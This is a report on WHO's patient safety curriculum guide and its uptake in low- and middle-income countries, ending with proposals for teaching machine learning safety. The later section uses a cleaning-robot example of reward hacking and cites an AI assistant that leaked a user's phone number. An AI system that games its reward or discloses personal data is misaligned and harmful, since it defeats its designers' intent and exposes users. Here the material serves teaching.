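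The evidence for the main finding is fairly good, since teachers and students from different professions gave similar accounts. But WHO relied on what people said about their courses, and it had told staff why patient safety mattered before asking them about it. It also used its own guide to define what counted as a gap. WHO notes that patients and policymakers did not contribute to the recommendations. The mission report gives the numbers of pharmacy and allied health participants as "X", so readers can't tell how many people took part.

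The mission shows how hard it is to answer a survey about a national curriculum. Saudi students in several professions were learning about infection control and medication errors, so an official could truthfully have said that their courses included patient safety, even though a student taking them might never have heard the term. WHO's survey could not distinguish such scattered teaching from a planned programme.

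The mission also gives reason to doubt that a successful pilot spreads far to other schools. Fifteen years after a Saudi school tried the guide, WHO was introducing it to the country's deans and teachers again. That school may have kept teaching the topics, but WHO did not report results for individual universities. If the school did keep teaching them, its example had not been enough to change the others.

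### The guide today

WHO has not replaced the 2011 edition. In June 2026, WHO still offered it, with slides and handouts for the eleven topics, on its education and training page, which did not mention a revision. Governments that follow the action plan are therefore adopting a 15-year-old guide.

Much of the 2011 guide has aged well. People still forget things, misread labels and hesitate to correct a senior colleague, and a lecturer can teach hindsight bias from the text unchanged. The guide's coverage of information technology is a bigger problem, because the subject appears only under human factors. In WHO's survey, nearly 90% of countries reported having adopted electronic health records. Students who will order drugs on a screen need to know how software can both prevent and cause errors.

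Canada has updated its list of patient safety competencies. The 2020 version, which WHO reproduces, still has six areas, but it now puts quality improvement alongside risk and refers to "system factors" instead of environmental ones. WHO lets schools adapt its guide, so they can make similar changes. This will be hardest for the schools with the least expertise, which also most need a ready-made guide.

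A new edition could also be easier to translate. WHO published its 2024 report under a licence that lets anyone translate or adapt it for non-commercial use, as long as they add a disclaimer and share the result on the same terms. Translators of the 2011 edition need WHO's permission first.

Delegates from 64 countries discussed the gaps that the survey found at a summit in Manila in April 2025, according to WHO's *The 7th Global Ministerial Summit on Patient Safety 2025* (2025). WHO planned to repeat the survey every two years, but in June 2026 WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* still had only the results from 2022 and 2023. Without a second set of results, there is no way to tell how many of the roughly 49 countries that were working on adopting the guide have finished.

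## Use in low- and middle-income countries

Ten of the twelve schools in the WHO field test were in low- and middle-income countries, as were five of the ten in the Aberdeen evaluation. Neither study includes separate results for these countries, and WHO helped all these schools. Schools that used the guide on their own have published much less. A Jordanian university taught two of the guide's eleven topics to nursing students, who felt better informed afterwards. Most of the other studies measure what students already know or whether teachers would accept the guide, so they can't show how well it works. There is almost no evidence on whether the pilot schools kept teaching it.

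### Two topics in Jordan

In *The patient safety curriculum*, Al-Nawafleh, Musleh and Nawafleh (2024) describe teaching 373 nursing students at a public university in Jordan in late 2019. They lacked the funding and resources to teach all eleven topics, so they taught only Topic 1, on what patient safety is, and Topic 9, on infection control. They started from WHO's lectures but used recent Jordanian incidents as the cases, which the university's staff analysed.

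The students' regular lecturers seem to have taught the sessions within several existing courses. Al-Nawafleh and colleagues don't give the number of hours, but the timing of their surveys suggests that the sessions were spread over about a month.

They used the field test's questionnaire, in which students rate 23 statements from 1 to 5. In September, 253 students completed it, and in December, two months after the last session, 218 did. These are some of the average ratings:

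| Statement or subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of health organisations' role in error reporting | 1.90 | 2.87 |
| Knowledge of how to report an error | 2.34 | 2.92 |
| Knowledge of the types of error | 2.92 | 3.27 |
| It would be easy to tell others about my own error | 3.35 | 3.51 |
| I am confident about speaking to someone who neglects safety | 3.48 | 3.42 |
| It is important to learn how to deal with my errors | 4.49 | 4.23 |

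Ratings rose on all seven knowledge questions, from an average of 2.72 to 3.23. The largest rise was for the question on organisations' role in error reporting, which is a little surprising because reporting belongs mainly to topics these students did not take. The discussion of real Jordanian incidents may explain this.

Students' personal attitudes to safety did not improve, with ratings falling on all four statements. Al-Nawafleh and colleagues nevertheless present the fall on the last statement in the table as students recognising how important it is to learn to deal with their errors. As in the two trials, students started with very high ratings, which left little room for a rise.

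The published significance tests are also misleading. The p-values in the tables match the correlations between the first and second ratings, which show only whether students who gave high ratings in September also gave high ones in December, not whether the average changed. Recalculating the tests from the published averages and spreads suggests that all seven gains in knowledge and two of the four falls in attitude are unlikely to be due to chance. The small rises in students' willingness to talk about their own errors, which the article reports as significant, could easily be due to chance.

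The study had no control group, and the students may have learnt about safety on placements during the same three months. Al-Nawafleh and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also asked two or three factual questions on each topic, but their article doesn't report the scores. Those scores would have been more useful than the ratings, because students in the field test felt they knew more about error even though their test scores on it fell.

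This is decent evidence that a school with little money can adapt two topics and teach them to several hundred students, but much weaker evidence that the students learnt the material.

### Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia

In Pakistan, one university asked its teachers about the guide without teaching from it, and another taught patient safety without using the guide.

*Strengths, weaknesses, opportunities, and threats analysis of integrating the World Health Organization patient safety curriculum* (Misbah and Mahboob, 2017) reports interviews at Riphah International University in Islamabad with nine senior teachers and the director of its new institute for health-care safety. The interviewees thought the guide was flexible and easy to implement. They preferred to teach it in modules because they thought introducing it all at once could strain a school's resources. They also wanted one institution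 to try it before others followed.

Nobody at Riphah had yet taught a topic for the study, so the description of the curriculum as "easy to implement" was a prediction. Many interviewees had qualifications in medical education, which probably made them more open to a new curriculum than their colleagues.

The second was Aga Khan University in Karachi, which ran a four-and-a-half-day course for medical and nursing students in 2021 and 2022. The university modelled the course on one at Johns Hopkins University in the United States (Ayub, Afzal and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring medical and nursing students’ perceptions about a patient safety course*). The Karachi course covered many of the same topics as the guide, including human factors, teamwork, learning from errors and infection control, and added sessions on managing conflict and keeping medical records. The speakers used local examples,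 though one of the main cases was a death at the Johns Hopkins Hospital.

At 90 minutes each, the eleven WHO topics would take 16.5 hours, so they would probably all have fit into four and a half days. Ayub and colleagues don't say why the university chose another model. One of them works at Johns Hopkins, and a partner with experienced teachers can give a school help beyond what a manual provides.

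Of the 641 students enrolled, 577 wrote reflections at the end of the course. About 28% of the medical students mentioned systems thinking or avoiding blame, compared with 8% of the nursing students. Nursing students wrote more often about preventing errors (57%, compared with 40% of medical students). However, what students choose to write about is a poor measure of what they know. The reflections were also part of the course assessment, and one suggested question was how the course had changed the student's thinking, which encourages a favourable answer.

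Patient safety teaching seems fairly common in Brazilian nursing schools. In *Internal structure validity of the Brazilian version of the Health Professional Education*, Pereira, Haddad and colleagues (2026) tested a questionnaire on 402 final-year nursing students at 17 institutions. About 87% of the students said they had had a class on patient safety.

Pereira and colleagues also report that 154 students, or 50.6%, had taken a dedicated course. But 154 is 38% of 402, so about 100 students must have left this question unanswered. Most of the students were in one state, Paraná, and the researchers did not ask whether the students' teachers used the guide. The survey still suggests that a middle-income country can include patient safety in many of its courses.

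Results from Ethiopia are less encouraging. *Patient safety knowledge, attitude and practice among undergraduate health science students*, a survey at Jimma University, found that fewer than half of the students had good knowledge of patient safety and only a quarter had good safety practice. It concluded that informal teaching had failed and that every health course should include patient safety. Jimma was not a pilot school, so these results are not evidence of the guide's quality, but they show that much remained to be done in a country where two universities had already tried it.

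### What happened at the pilot schools

Every school in the Aberdeen evaluation told Patey and colleagues that it planned to keep and develop its patient safety teaching. A school that has just finished a project with WHO is likely to say this, and there is very little evidence about what these schools did next.

The two Ethiopian schools were Gondar, with about 80 medical students in each year, and Mekelle, with about 40. Gondar later joined the field test, but neither university appears to have published a follow-up after the trials. There also appears to be no published follow-up from India, where Maulana Azad Medical College took part in the Aberdeen evaluation and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences took part in the field test.

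The University of Peradeniya in Sri Lanka joined the field test. Well over a decade later, Dissanayake and Warnakulasuriya (2025), in *A critical realist analysis of nursing educators' willingness to learn and teach*, wrote that very little was known about the current level of patient safety education in the country. They planned to study 10 universities and 16 nurses' training schools, partly to find out how much their courses covered adverse events. Peradeniya may still have been teaching the topics, but no results are available to confirm this.

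The clearest hint that the teaching did not last comes from Jordan. The Jordan University of Science and Technology taught nursing and midwifery students in the field test. Yet Al-Nawafleh and colleagues, writing about a different university, state that no Jordanian nursing programme had formal training specifically in patient safety. The field-test university may have dropped the topics, or it may have absorbed them into other courses where an outsider would not notice them. Al-Nawafleh and colleagues could also have been wrong.

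The trials ended too early to show whether the Patan Academy of Health Sciences in Nepal, the University of Zimbabwe and Cairo University kept teaching from the guide. Patan, for example, was a new medical school with about 50 students a year. It taught from the guide during the trial, but we don't know whether the next year's students had the same classes.

The schools may have continued teaching the material without publishing later reports, since a lecturer can publish an article about a new course but rarely one saying that it ran again the following year. WHO knew which schools had taken part, and could have emailed each of the roughly 20 schools a few years later to ask which topics they still taught. Their replies would have been better evidence of whether the teaching continued than anything now available.

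Two of the four African schools withdrew from the Aberdeen evaluation, compared with one of the nine from other regions. These numbers are too small to show that schools in poorer countries found the evaluation harder.

### How far countries had got by 2016

For a wider survey, *What stage are low-income and middle-income countries (LMICs) at with patient safety*, Ginsburg, Dhingra-Kumar and Donaldson (2017) contacted 85 officials in health ministries and WHO offices in January 2016. Of the 44 who replied, 30 said their country was still considering or planning a patient safety curriculum. Five said their country was delivering one, and four said it had made patient safety part of all health education.

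The 44 officials who gave these replies came from only 27 countries, but Ginsburg and colleagues present the replies as results for 44 countries. A country with several officials in the survey could therefore count more than once. The survey also left out WHO's African region, which has the highest proportion of low-income countries.

Adoption was probably lower than these results suggest, because most of the initial non-respondents who answered a follow-up said they knew of no work on a patient safety curriculum. The disappointing results are also easier to believe because two of the three authors had links to WHO, which gave them more reason to report success than failure. Neelam Dhingra-Kumar worked there, and Liam Donaldson had written the foreword to the 2009 edition.

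In April 2016 the researchers surveyed people with closer knowledge of health education, and 31 replied. Fifteen of the 21 who answered a question about their curriculum were using a WHO guide or an adapted version. The researchers also asked about obstacles, and 21 people answered. With 21 answers, one person changes a result by about five percentage points, so readers can use the figures to see which obstacles are common but not to rank them precisely.

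### The obstacles

The most common obstacle, reported by 14 of the 21 people, was that teachers had not had enough training to deliver the curriculum. The staff at Riphah also thought their colleagues would need training first. This lack of training seems to affect which topics students learn. Among 17 respondents whose organisations were introducing a curriculum, 12 said students had learnt what patient safety is and ten said they had learnt medication safety, but only seven mentioned human factors and three mentioned being an effective team member.

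Training alone may not be enough, because teachers also have to want to teach the subject. Seven of the 21 said that teachers lacked enthusiasm or did not take a meaningful part. Ginsburg and colleagues found that administrators tended to complain that teachers did not support the change, while teachers complained that they had not been given the resources. Both could easily be right, since a lecturer who has to prepare an unfamiliar class without extra time or pay has a good reason to be unenthusiastic.

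The effect of language is harder to assess because both trials used schools that could work in English. Farley and colleagues report that most teachers in the field test found the guide's English easy to understand, but that English would make the guide harder to accept in some countries. They received four of their interviews as written comments, partly because of language problems. A translated guide helps the teacher, but a small college may also need cases and exam questions in the students' language.

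Participants in the field test worried that the guide would be hard to use in clinics and other "resource-limited settings". Many of its examples come from well-equipped hospitals. The vincristine case, for instance, assumes a hospital that treats cancer and can replace syringes with small infusion bags. A student nurse in a rural clinic can still learn from it why warnings fail, but she can't copy the solution. She would learn more from a case about a clinic that has run out of gloves or a nurse who has too many patients.

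Large classes make the recommended methods difficult. Maulana Azad had about 180 students in each year, and Aga Khan had to divide its 641 students into five groups that still averaged almost 130. A tutor in the Aberdeen evaluation thought small groups would be best for infection control but would take more time. Another tutor found it difficult to coordinate teachers from microbiology, medicine, surgery and anaesthesia. Richer countries also have large classes, with about 240 students in each year at Sydney. The problem is having too few tutors for them, and none of these studies measured how much this shortage affected learning.

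Students at some hospitals have few incident reports to learn from. According to Dissanayake and Warnakulasuriya, Sri Lanka did not introduce forms for reporting adverse events in its state hospitals until 2016, several years after Peradeniya joined the field test. In 2019 staff reported 10,324 events, 30% of which were falls. Nurses may find it safer to report a fall than a wrong dose, because a fall is hard to hide and often nobody's fault.

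Attitudes to blame make this harder to change. Dissanayake and Warnakulasuriya cite a survey in which 38% of Sri Lankan student nurses agreed with blaming and punishing people who make errors. Al-Nawafleh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 158 final-year nursing students in Jordan, in which only 25% had used an incident report for errors they had seen. Teaching students to report errors achieves little if their hospital has no reporting form or punishes people who fill it in. Without reports, teachers also lack local cases to use in class.

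Finally, schools often have no regulator requiring them to teach patient safety. Nine of the 21 people in Ginsburg and colleagues' survey cited a lack of government commitment, such as continuing funding, and eight said the curriculum fitted poorly with things like professional regulation and teachers' pay. Seven said it did not match how their schools assessed students. The Riphah interviewees wanted the Pakistan Medical and Dental Council to make the subject compulsory, but Misbah and Mahboob did not interview anyone from the council, so we don't know why it had not. Al-Nawafleh and colleagues report that even the bodies regulating curricula in Jordan had resisted.

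### What helped

Schools recommend using local cases more consistently than any other change to the guide. The Jordanian team used local incidents, and several field test schools rewrote cases or added their own. At Aga Khan, about 31% of medical students and 32% of nursing students mentioned the use of examples in their reflections. None of these studies compared classes using local cases with classes using WHO's, so the effect of local cases on learning is unknown. But they take little extra effort to use once a teacher has found them, and students are unlikely to dismiss an accident in their own city as a foreign problem.

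A committed teacher also seems to matter. Lead tutors in the Aberdeen evaluation said the critical step was finding someone with "personal drive" who already believed in the subject. In Ginsburg and colleagues' survey, 16 of the 17 people who answered questions about planning said a person or team with enough authority had taken the lead. This advantage can be lost if they leave. Four of the 21 people asked about obstacles named a change of leadership around the time the curriculum was introduced.

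Schools can add patient safety more easily when they are already changing their courses. Patan, a new medical school, could include it from the start. The Jordanian university was revising its nursing curriculum on the recommendation of a council of university deans, and patient safety was one of the subjects it wanted to add. A school with a settled timetable has to find another occasion, such as a review by its accrediting body.

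These studies report no order from a regulator. The closest thing to one is the Jordanian deans' recommendation. Ginsburg and colleagues cite Australia and the United Kingdom as examples of countries where regulators require schools to show that they teach patient safety. Pakistan has made some progress towards a national requirement. Ayub and colleagues cite a study in which the leaders of 88 medical schools chose patient safety as one of their top three reforms to the national curriculum. A requirement would probably get more schools to start teaching patient safety, but they would still need trained teachers.

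The evidence for all these aids comes mostly from schools that succeeded in teaching some patient safety. Other schools may have had a committed teacher and good local cases but still failed, and they would have been less likely to publish their results.

### Whether the guide fits every country

WHO wanted the guide to suit all cultures and different education systems. All 12 schools in the field test told Farley and colleagues that its contents were culturally appropriate for their countries. About 84% of the students who answered a question on this rated the presentation 4 or 5 out of 5. The Riphah interviewees approved of the guide, provided that teachers could adapt it to national conditions.

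The schools found the guide adaptable, but the weakness they mentioned most often was the need to adapt it. In Ginsburg and colleagues' survey, five of the 21 people said their leaders saw the curriculum as externally imposed and irrelevant to their setting. Three said its values, such as the systems approach, conflicted with those of their organisation. The Riphah interviewees expected resistance because Pakistani health care lacked a safety culture.

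The favourable judgements deserve some weight because they came from teachers and students on several continents. But their universities had all volunteered and could work in English. Teachers at a small nursing college far from the capital might judge the guide differently. WHO also set itself a broader test than whether the guide was "culturally appropriate". A lecturer may find the topic on human factors culturally appropriate and still be unable to teach it.

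The guide's ideas seem easier to adopt across countries than its teaching methods, because small-group teaching, simulations and trained tutors are much more available in some countries than in others.

A comparison with Saudi Arabia, a high-income neighbour of Jordan, supports the same conclusion. *Preparing safe doctors through innovative methodologies* describes a Saudi course for medical students that covered all eleven topics, adapted to local needs. The Jordanian team also adapted the guide successfully, but included only two topics because it lacked the resources for the other nine, not because they were unsuitable for Jordan. Two schools are too few for a firm conclusion, particularly as they taught different professions.

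## What a shared machine learning safety curriculum could take from the guide

Machine learning is a way of building software by training it on examples instead of writing out every rule. Machine learning safety is the study of how to keep these systems from causing harm because they fail, are misused or pursue the wrong aims. Lecturers who want to teach it in 2026 can already find free textbooks, recorded talks and whole online courses, which is more than medical teachers had to work with in 2009. But most of this material is for people who have chosen to study safety. Very little of it helps a lecturer fit two hours of safety into a course that every computing student takes, which is the kind of help WHO's guide tried to give medical teachers.

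### Teaching material in 2026

The most conventional textbook is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* by Hendrycks (2024), who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. The book is free to read online and covers subjects from adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a system fail) to international treaties. The Center also offers a shorter, updated version on Coursera, with three modules on what AI can do, its main risks and how to govern it.

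A lecturer could easily set one chapter or module as reading, but the Center's taught course is much too long to insert anywhere. *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, a notice to political scientists, put the course's workload at about five hours a week from November 2025 to the start of February 2026, or roughly 65 hours.

BlueDot Impact runs online courses of 25 to 40 hours. Most participants start with one on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Technical AI Safety* is a more specialised course with live discussion groups. People without the background for it can first take a two-hour course on the foundations of AI. That course is short enough to fit into a university class, but it covers material that computing students already learn in their degrees.

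Teachers get the most help from the *AI Safety Atlas*, a nine-chapter online textbook that Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) wrote at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* page offers discussion guides, other resources for instructors and help with designing a course. The French institutions ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay used the Atlas to build a master's course of seven two-hour sessions and a project.

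However, most people who read it as part of an organised course are outside universities. CeSIA's *Impact* page lists about 150 university students a year and more than 550 people in bootcamps and other training programmes.

The Atlas also has far fewer people behind it than the 2011 edition of WHO's guide had. In 2025 its team had one full-time member and was seeking between €47,000 for six months and €183,000 for a year, according to its funding proposal, Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*. An online directory, Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), still listed the project as active as of the entry's last update in July 2026.

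Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* is the easiest material to insert. It consists of 75 minutes of recorded talks and exercises, with slides and a workbook. Part of it explains DeepMind's own approach to the problems, so a lecturer should probably add a reading from someone who disagrees.

### What anyone has measured

The organisations behind these courses mostly publish attendance figures and ratings. BlueDot Impact also says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of its more than 10,000 alumni would be over 2,500 people, but on its technical course page BlueDot says only that hundreds now work in the field. The 25% may cover only some courses, or include jobs outside the field. Either way, many participants apply because they want a career in AI safety, and some would have found one without the course.

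The Atlas team asks students to rate each chapter. According to the funding proposal, newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5 and older ones 3.7. The team is aiming for 4.5 on how well students feel they understand the material and how likely they are to recommend it. There is good reason to choose another target, because students in WHO's field test felt they knew more about types of error even though scores on that topic fell.

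The most detailed evaluation comes from a university in Tokyo. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course for 35 students that involved no programming. The course moved from the basics of machine learning to alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intended. Students discussed failures in groups and planned how to test for them.

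Nineteen students answered a survey at the end, rating how far they had achieved three aims: learning the basics, learning about applications, and reasoning about ethics and safety. For each aim, 16 gave one of the top two ratings, one was neutral and two gave the lowest rating.

Phan and colleagues think the similar results suggest that mixing technical lectures with group analysis helped students reason about safety. It is at least as likely that respondents gave similar answers to every question, in which case the survey mainly measures how much they liked the course. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to reply, and they plan to test students before and after the next course.

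### What universities teach

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted safety teaching specifically. The closest ones counted AI ethics teaching, which overlaps with safety but also includes subjects such as privacy and fairness.

Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, reviewed 3,395 computing syllabuses from leading engineering institutions and found substantial AI ethics content in 75 of them, or 2.2%. About 60% of those 75 courses spent a single session on it. Only 16%, or about 12 courses, covered safety and robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile conditions). Aljedaani and Parthasarathy (2026), in *How AI Ethics is Taught*, found AI ethics in 83 of 955 AI syllabuses from top American universities, or 8.7%, usually for one or two sessions.

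The Indian sample included other computing courses while the American one was limited to AI, so these percentages don't show that American universities teach more AI ethics. Both surveys also relied on public syllabuses, and a lecturer may spend half an hour on adversarial attacks without listing them, just as ward nurses teach patient safety that no medical school has written down.

Some universities offer separate courses on safety. Phan and colleagues list examples at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute ran a seminar on trustworthy machine learning in autumn 2025 for students who already knew the basics (*CSCI 6962/4180 Trustworthy Machine Learning, Fall 2025*). Electives like these will mostly attract students who are already interested.

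Safety will reach the others only if it is part of a course they would take anyway, and many departments offer few AI courses. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) cites an American survey in which only 34% of respondents said their department offered more than two undergraduate AI courses in 2023–24. The introductory course is therefore the obvious place to teach safety.

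At least one introductory course already starts with safety. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a course in which students first play a browser game by Frank Lantz, acting as an AI that makes paperclips. They then write two or three pages linking the game to ideas such as specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its goal in a way its designers didn't want. The course covers standard subjects, including search and reinforcement learning, in weeks 2 to 5. The game takes very little preparation, but an essay about it doesn't show whether students can find the same fault in a system they have built.

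### Which parts of the guide to copy

WHO's team could draw on the existing Australian framework when it wrote the guide. Machine learning has no agreed equivalent. The closest is the 2023 computer science curriculum from three professional bodies, the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the AAAI. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) lists that curriculum's 12 units on AI, none of which has safety in its title. The units include search, robotics, and "applications and societal impact".

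*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers safety much more fully, with sections on defining a system's purpose, checking that it works as specified and assessing the risk of losing control of it. But its priorities are for researchers, and some, such as secure infrastructure for evaluations, matter to a national laboratory but hardly at all to a second-year student. Curriculum writers would have to turn them into skills a graduate can use, such as testing a system on data unlike its training data. The Australian framework's levels of responsibility would help, because a manager who approves a release needs different skills from the programmer who built the system.

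Lecturers should have a say in which topics the curriculum covers. *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers* (2026) reports a survey of software engineering teachers that compared coverage of machine learning topics in their required courses with support for each topic. A safety curriculum could start with topics that have strong support but little coverage. The survey had only 36 valid responses, so a similar one on safety would need more before anyone relied on its rankings.

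The next step is to divide the material into topics that a lecturer can teach separately. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a reviewer of the Center for AI Safety's earlier course for machine learning researchers struggled to connect many of its parts to their sections or to safety as a whole. These connections are even harder to see when a lecturer uses only one part. WHO's hand-washing story, which runs through all eleven topics, is a simple way to show them, and a story about one failed AI product could do the same.

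A version of Part A, the guide's manual for teachers, would be the most valuable addition. The Atlas's discussion guides help someone who has already decided to run a safety course. A lecturer fitting safety into a full timetable also needs to know which week to use, what to cut, and how to mark the work.

Most machine learning lecturers could teach adversarial attacks without further preparation, but fewer have studied why organisations ignore warnings. Without training, they would probably choose the technical topics, just as schools in the WHO field test preferred clinical ones. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) recommends that universities train instructors repeatedly, which makes sense when the examples change every year.

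A shared curriculum could easily copy and improve on WHO's practice of letting users adapt the guide. CeSIA describes the Atlas as open source, and its team accepts edits from outside. A shared curriculum could also put a version number and date on every topic and collect lecturers' own cases, which WHO has no routine way of doing.

### Who could take charge

WHO could not make any university use the guide. It provided a trusted name, experts from every region and access to health ministries. Machine learning safety has no equivalent body, but a shared curriculum could get this support from more than one organisation.

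The ACM, IEEE and AAAI are best placed to maintain the list of competencies, since they already publish guidelines for computing degrees, but they can't guarantee that anyone will follow it. Mittal and colleagues say that the 2023 guidelines made AI ethics a core requirement, yet found it in very few Indian syllabuses in June 2025. Two years is not long for a university to change its courses, but the European Union's experience with patient safety training suggests that a recommendation alone may achieve little. The associations' previous guidelines came out ten years earlier, in 2013, so waiting for the next full edition would be a mistake.

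UNESCO, the UN agency for education, could reach ministries and help with translation. In 2024 it published AI competency frameworks for students and teachers, aimed mainly at schools. They cover understanding and using AI responsibly, but an engineer deciding whether a system is safe to release needs much more technical detail. UNESCO is therefore better suited to joining as a partner later than to writing the first version.

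The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a useful model for bringing experts together. Its advisory panel had nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, and more than 100 experts contributed and had full control of the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). But they were reviewing evidence, and a curriculum group would also need people who teach large introductory classes.

Doctors need a licence, so a regulator can make patient safety a condition of practising. None of these bodies can do the same for machine learning, because nobody needs a licence to train a model. The nearest substitute is the accreditation of computing degrees, which doesn't affect people who learn outside a university.

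### Three topics in a twelve-week course

Suppose a university lecturer wants to add three two-hour topics to an introductory machine learning course that runs for three hours a week over 12 weeks. The weeks, exercises and figures below are illustrative.

| Week and host subject | Topic | Exercise | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Measuring accuracy | When conditions change | Test an image classifier on darker photos than those in its training data | Exam question on where a new system is likely to fail |
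| 8. Reinforcement learning | Rewarding the wrong thing | Find a loophole in a cleaning robot's reward, then try to close it | Homework on an unfamiliar reward rule |
| 11. Putting a system into use | Deciding whether to release it | Review a real failure in small groups | One extra page in the final project |

In week 4, students have just learnt to judge a classifier, a program that sorts things such as photos into categories, by the share it gets right. Suppose one is right on 99% of clear photos and 60% of dark ones. On a test set of 900 clear photos and 100 dark ones, its accuracy is 95.1%, which looks excellent. If half the photos that users take are dark, its accuracy falls to 79.5%. Students calculate this by hand, then darken the test photos for a classifier they have trained and see how its accuracy changes.

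Week 8 is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For example, a cleaning robot might get one point for each piece of dirt it picks up. The room has ten pieces, and the robot has 50 moves. If it cleans the room in 20 moves and stops, it scores 10. But if it can dump dirt back onto the floor, it can spend the other 30 moves dumping pieces and picking them up again. Dumping a piece and picking it up takes two moves, so the robot earns another 15 points and finishes with 25.

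Each group of students then writes a better rule and gives it to another group to break. For example, a rule that takes away a point for each piece of dumped dirt makes the trick worthless, but someone may then notice that the robot could knock over a plant and collect the soil.

The case for week 11 could be an incident Mittal and colleagues mention, in which WhatsApp's AI assistant gave a user's phone number to a stranger. Students might first blame the model. The lecturer then asks what tests could have found the fault, who could have delayed the release and what that person knew at the time. WHO teaches this systems approach with the vincristine case. Each group then names a risk, a test for it and a remedy, as Phan and colleagues' students did in their midterm presentations. For the assessment, students add a page to their final project on one way their own system could cause harm, how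 they tested for it and what result would make them hold the system back.

The three topics take up six of the course's 36 hours, which is a lot to ask of a lecturer, but they displace perhaps three or four hours of other material because students have to learn about test sets and rewards anyway. Week 11 needs the most preparation because it has no calculation to work through and many lecturers will never have led a discussion like it. The manual should include likely answers and follow-up questions.

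AI tools can do much of this homework. The introductory course that starts with the paperclip game deals with this by expecting students to use AI and, in one exercise, requiring a log of every exchange. The lecturer could use the same rule for the cleaning robot homework, but should put the question on changed conditions in a supervised exam.

### A test with a comparison group

The three topics would be easier to recommend if someone tested them better than WHO tested its guide. Suppose 12 universities, each with 100 students in its introductory course, agree to take part. The organisers draw lots to choose six courses that will add the topics this year, while the other six teach as usual and add them for next year's students. This provides the comparison group that both WHO trials lacked, and every university still gets the material.

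All 1,200 students take a supervised test in week 1, in week 12 and a year later. They write the same private code on each paper, so researchers can compare each student's answers even if others drop out. The test has three versions, which students take in different orders, so nobody sees a question twice. The organisers try out the questions beforehand and adjust them until students who haven't studied the topics get about 40% right. That leaves room for improvement and avoids the very low scores of the field test.

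The effective sample is smaller than 1,200 because students in the same course share a teacher. If 5% of the variation in scores is between courses, the usual correction divides the number of students by 1 + (99 × 0.05), or 5.95. The 1,200 students then provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. That is enough to detect a moderate difference between the two groups, about 0.4 standard deviations. Adjusting for scores on the first test would let the trial detect a smaller difference. Recruiting more universities would improve the trial much more than recruiting more students at each one.

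Training is also easier to evaluate in machine learning than in medicine, because much of a student's practice is stored in files. Researchers can't easily follow 1,200 nurses around hospital wards, but they can collect projects from a later programming course whose instructions don't mention safety and have markers check whether students tested their systems under changed conditions anyway. The markers shouldn't know which students took the safety topics. Student projects don't involve the same pressure from deadlines and managers as commercial products, but they're much closer to real work than a questionnaire about intentions.

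People who did not write the curriculum should set the questions, publish their analysis plan in advance and report results for every topic, including any that get worse. Even then, the results would apply only to universities willing to take part. Lecturers who use one topic out of three shouldn't assume they will get the same benefit. *From Understanding to Creation* (2026), an account of an AI course for students of all subjects at George Mason University, gives similar advice to anyone who adopts only part of the course's design. The evaluation could not separate the effect of the teaching from the motivation of students who chose the course, or show whether their skills lasted beyond the semester.

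### Material that goes out of date

A lecturer can still teach most of WHO's 2011 guide, but a machine learning curriculum from that year would predate ChatGPT by more than ten years. The Atlas team calls the speed of the field "a big risk" and estimates that properly updating a section takes at least 20 hours. The book has nine chapters of three to five sections each, so updating all of it would take at least 540 to 900 hours, or about four to six months of full-time work. The team has started using AI to help keep up with new research.

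A shared curriculum could reduce this work by separating a stable core from parts that editors expect to replace. The dark photos and the cleaning robot belong in the core because they would illustrate the same point even as newer models came out. The WhatsApp case belongs with the replaceable parts, since an editor could swap it out each year without changing the lesson around it. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) similarly recommends that courses "design for transfer, not tools", because training on a particular product soon loses its value.

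There is a little evidence that a stable core is possible. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs an eight-week reading group and revised its curriculum between spring and summer 2026. In MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the first four units cover the same subjects in both versions, and only one title changed. But the versions are only a few months apart, which is a very short test.

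The bigger danger is that editors keep replacing the cases without noticing that the curriculum needs a new topic. A course from a few years ago might not have covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, and new cases about chatbots would not have filled that gap. The group in charge should therefore review the list of topics every year or two and be willing to remove some, since the host course will not get any longer.

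### Experts who disagree

The Australian and Canadian patient safety frameworks agreed closely on general ideas, but AI experts disagree even about what the main danger is. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes the report's caution that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI systems.

The textbooks also differ in their priorities. The Atlas team, which has an interest in the comparison, says the Center for AI Safety's book devotes much of its space to safety engineering, complex systems and problems of cooperation, and covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) in one subsection. The Atlas has a chapter on each of those last three topics.

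A shared curriculum doesn't have to settle how likely a catastrophe is. Lecturers who disagree about that can still agree that a classifier may fail on dark photos and that a model may exploit a badly written reward, because students can see both happen in class. The core could cover only what a class can demonstrate or calculate. An optional topic could cover forecasts and give the best arguments on each side.

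People who think loss of control is the most important risk will find it strange that this compromise makes the topic optional, and will see the core as ordinary good engineering. Their objection is reasonable, but a lecturer who considers the risk remote is much more likely to teach the cleaning robot example than a course about AGI. Students who understand why the robot cheats are also better prepared to follow the argument about more capable systems.

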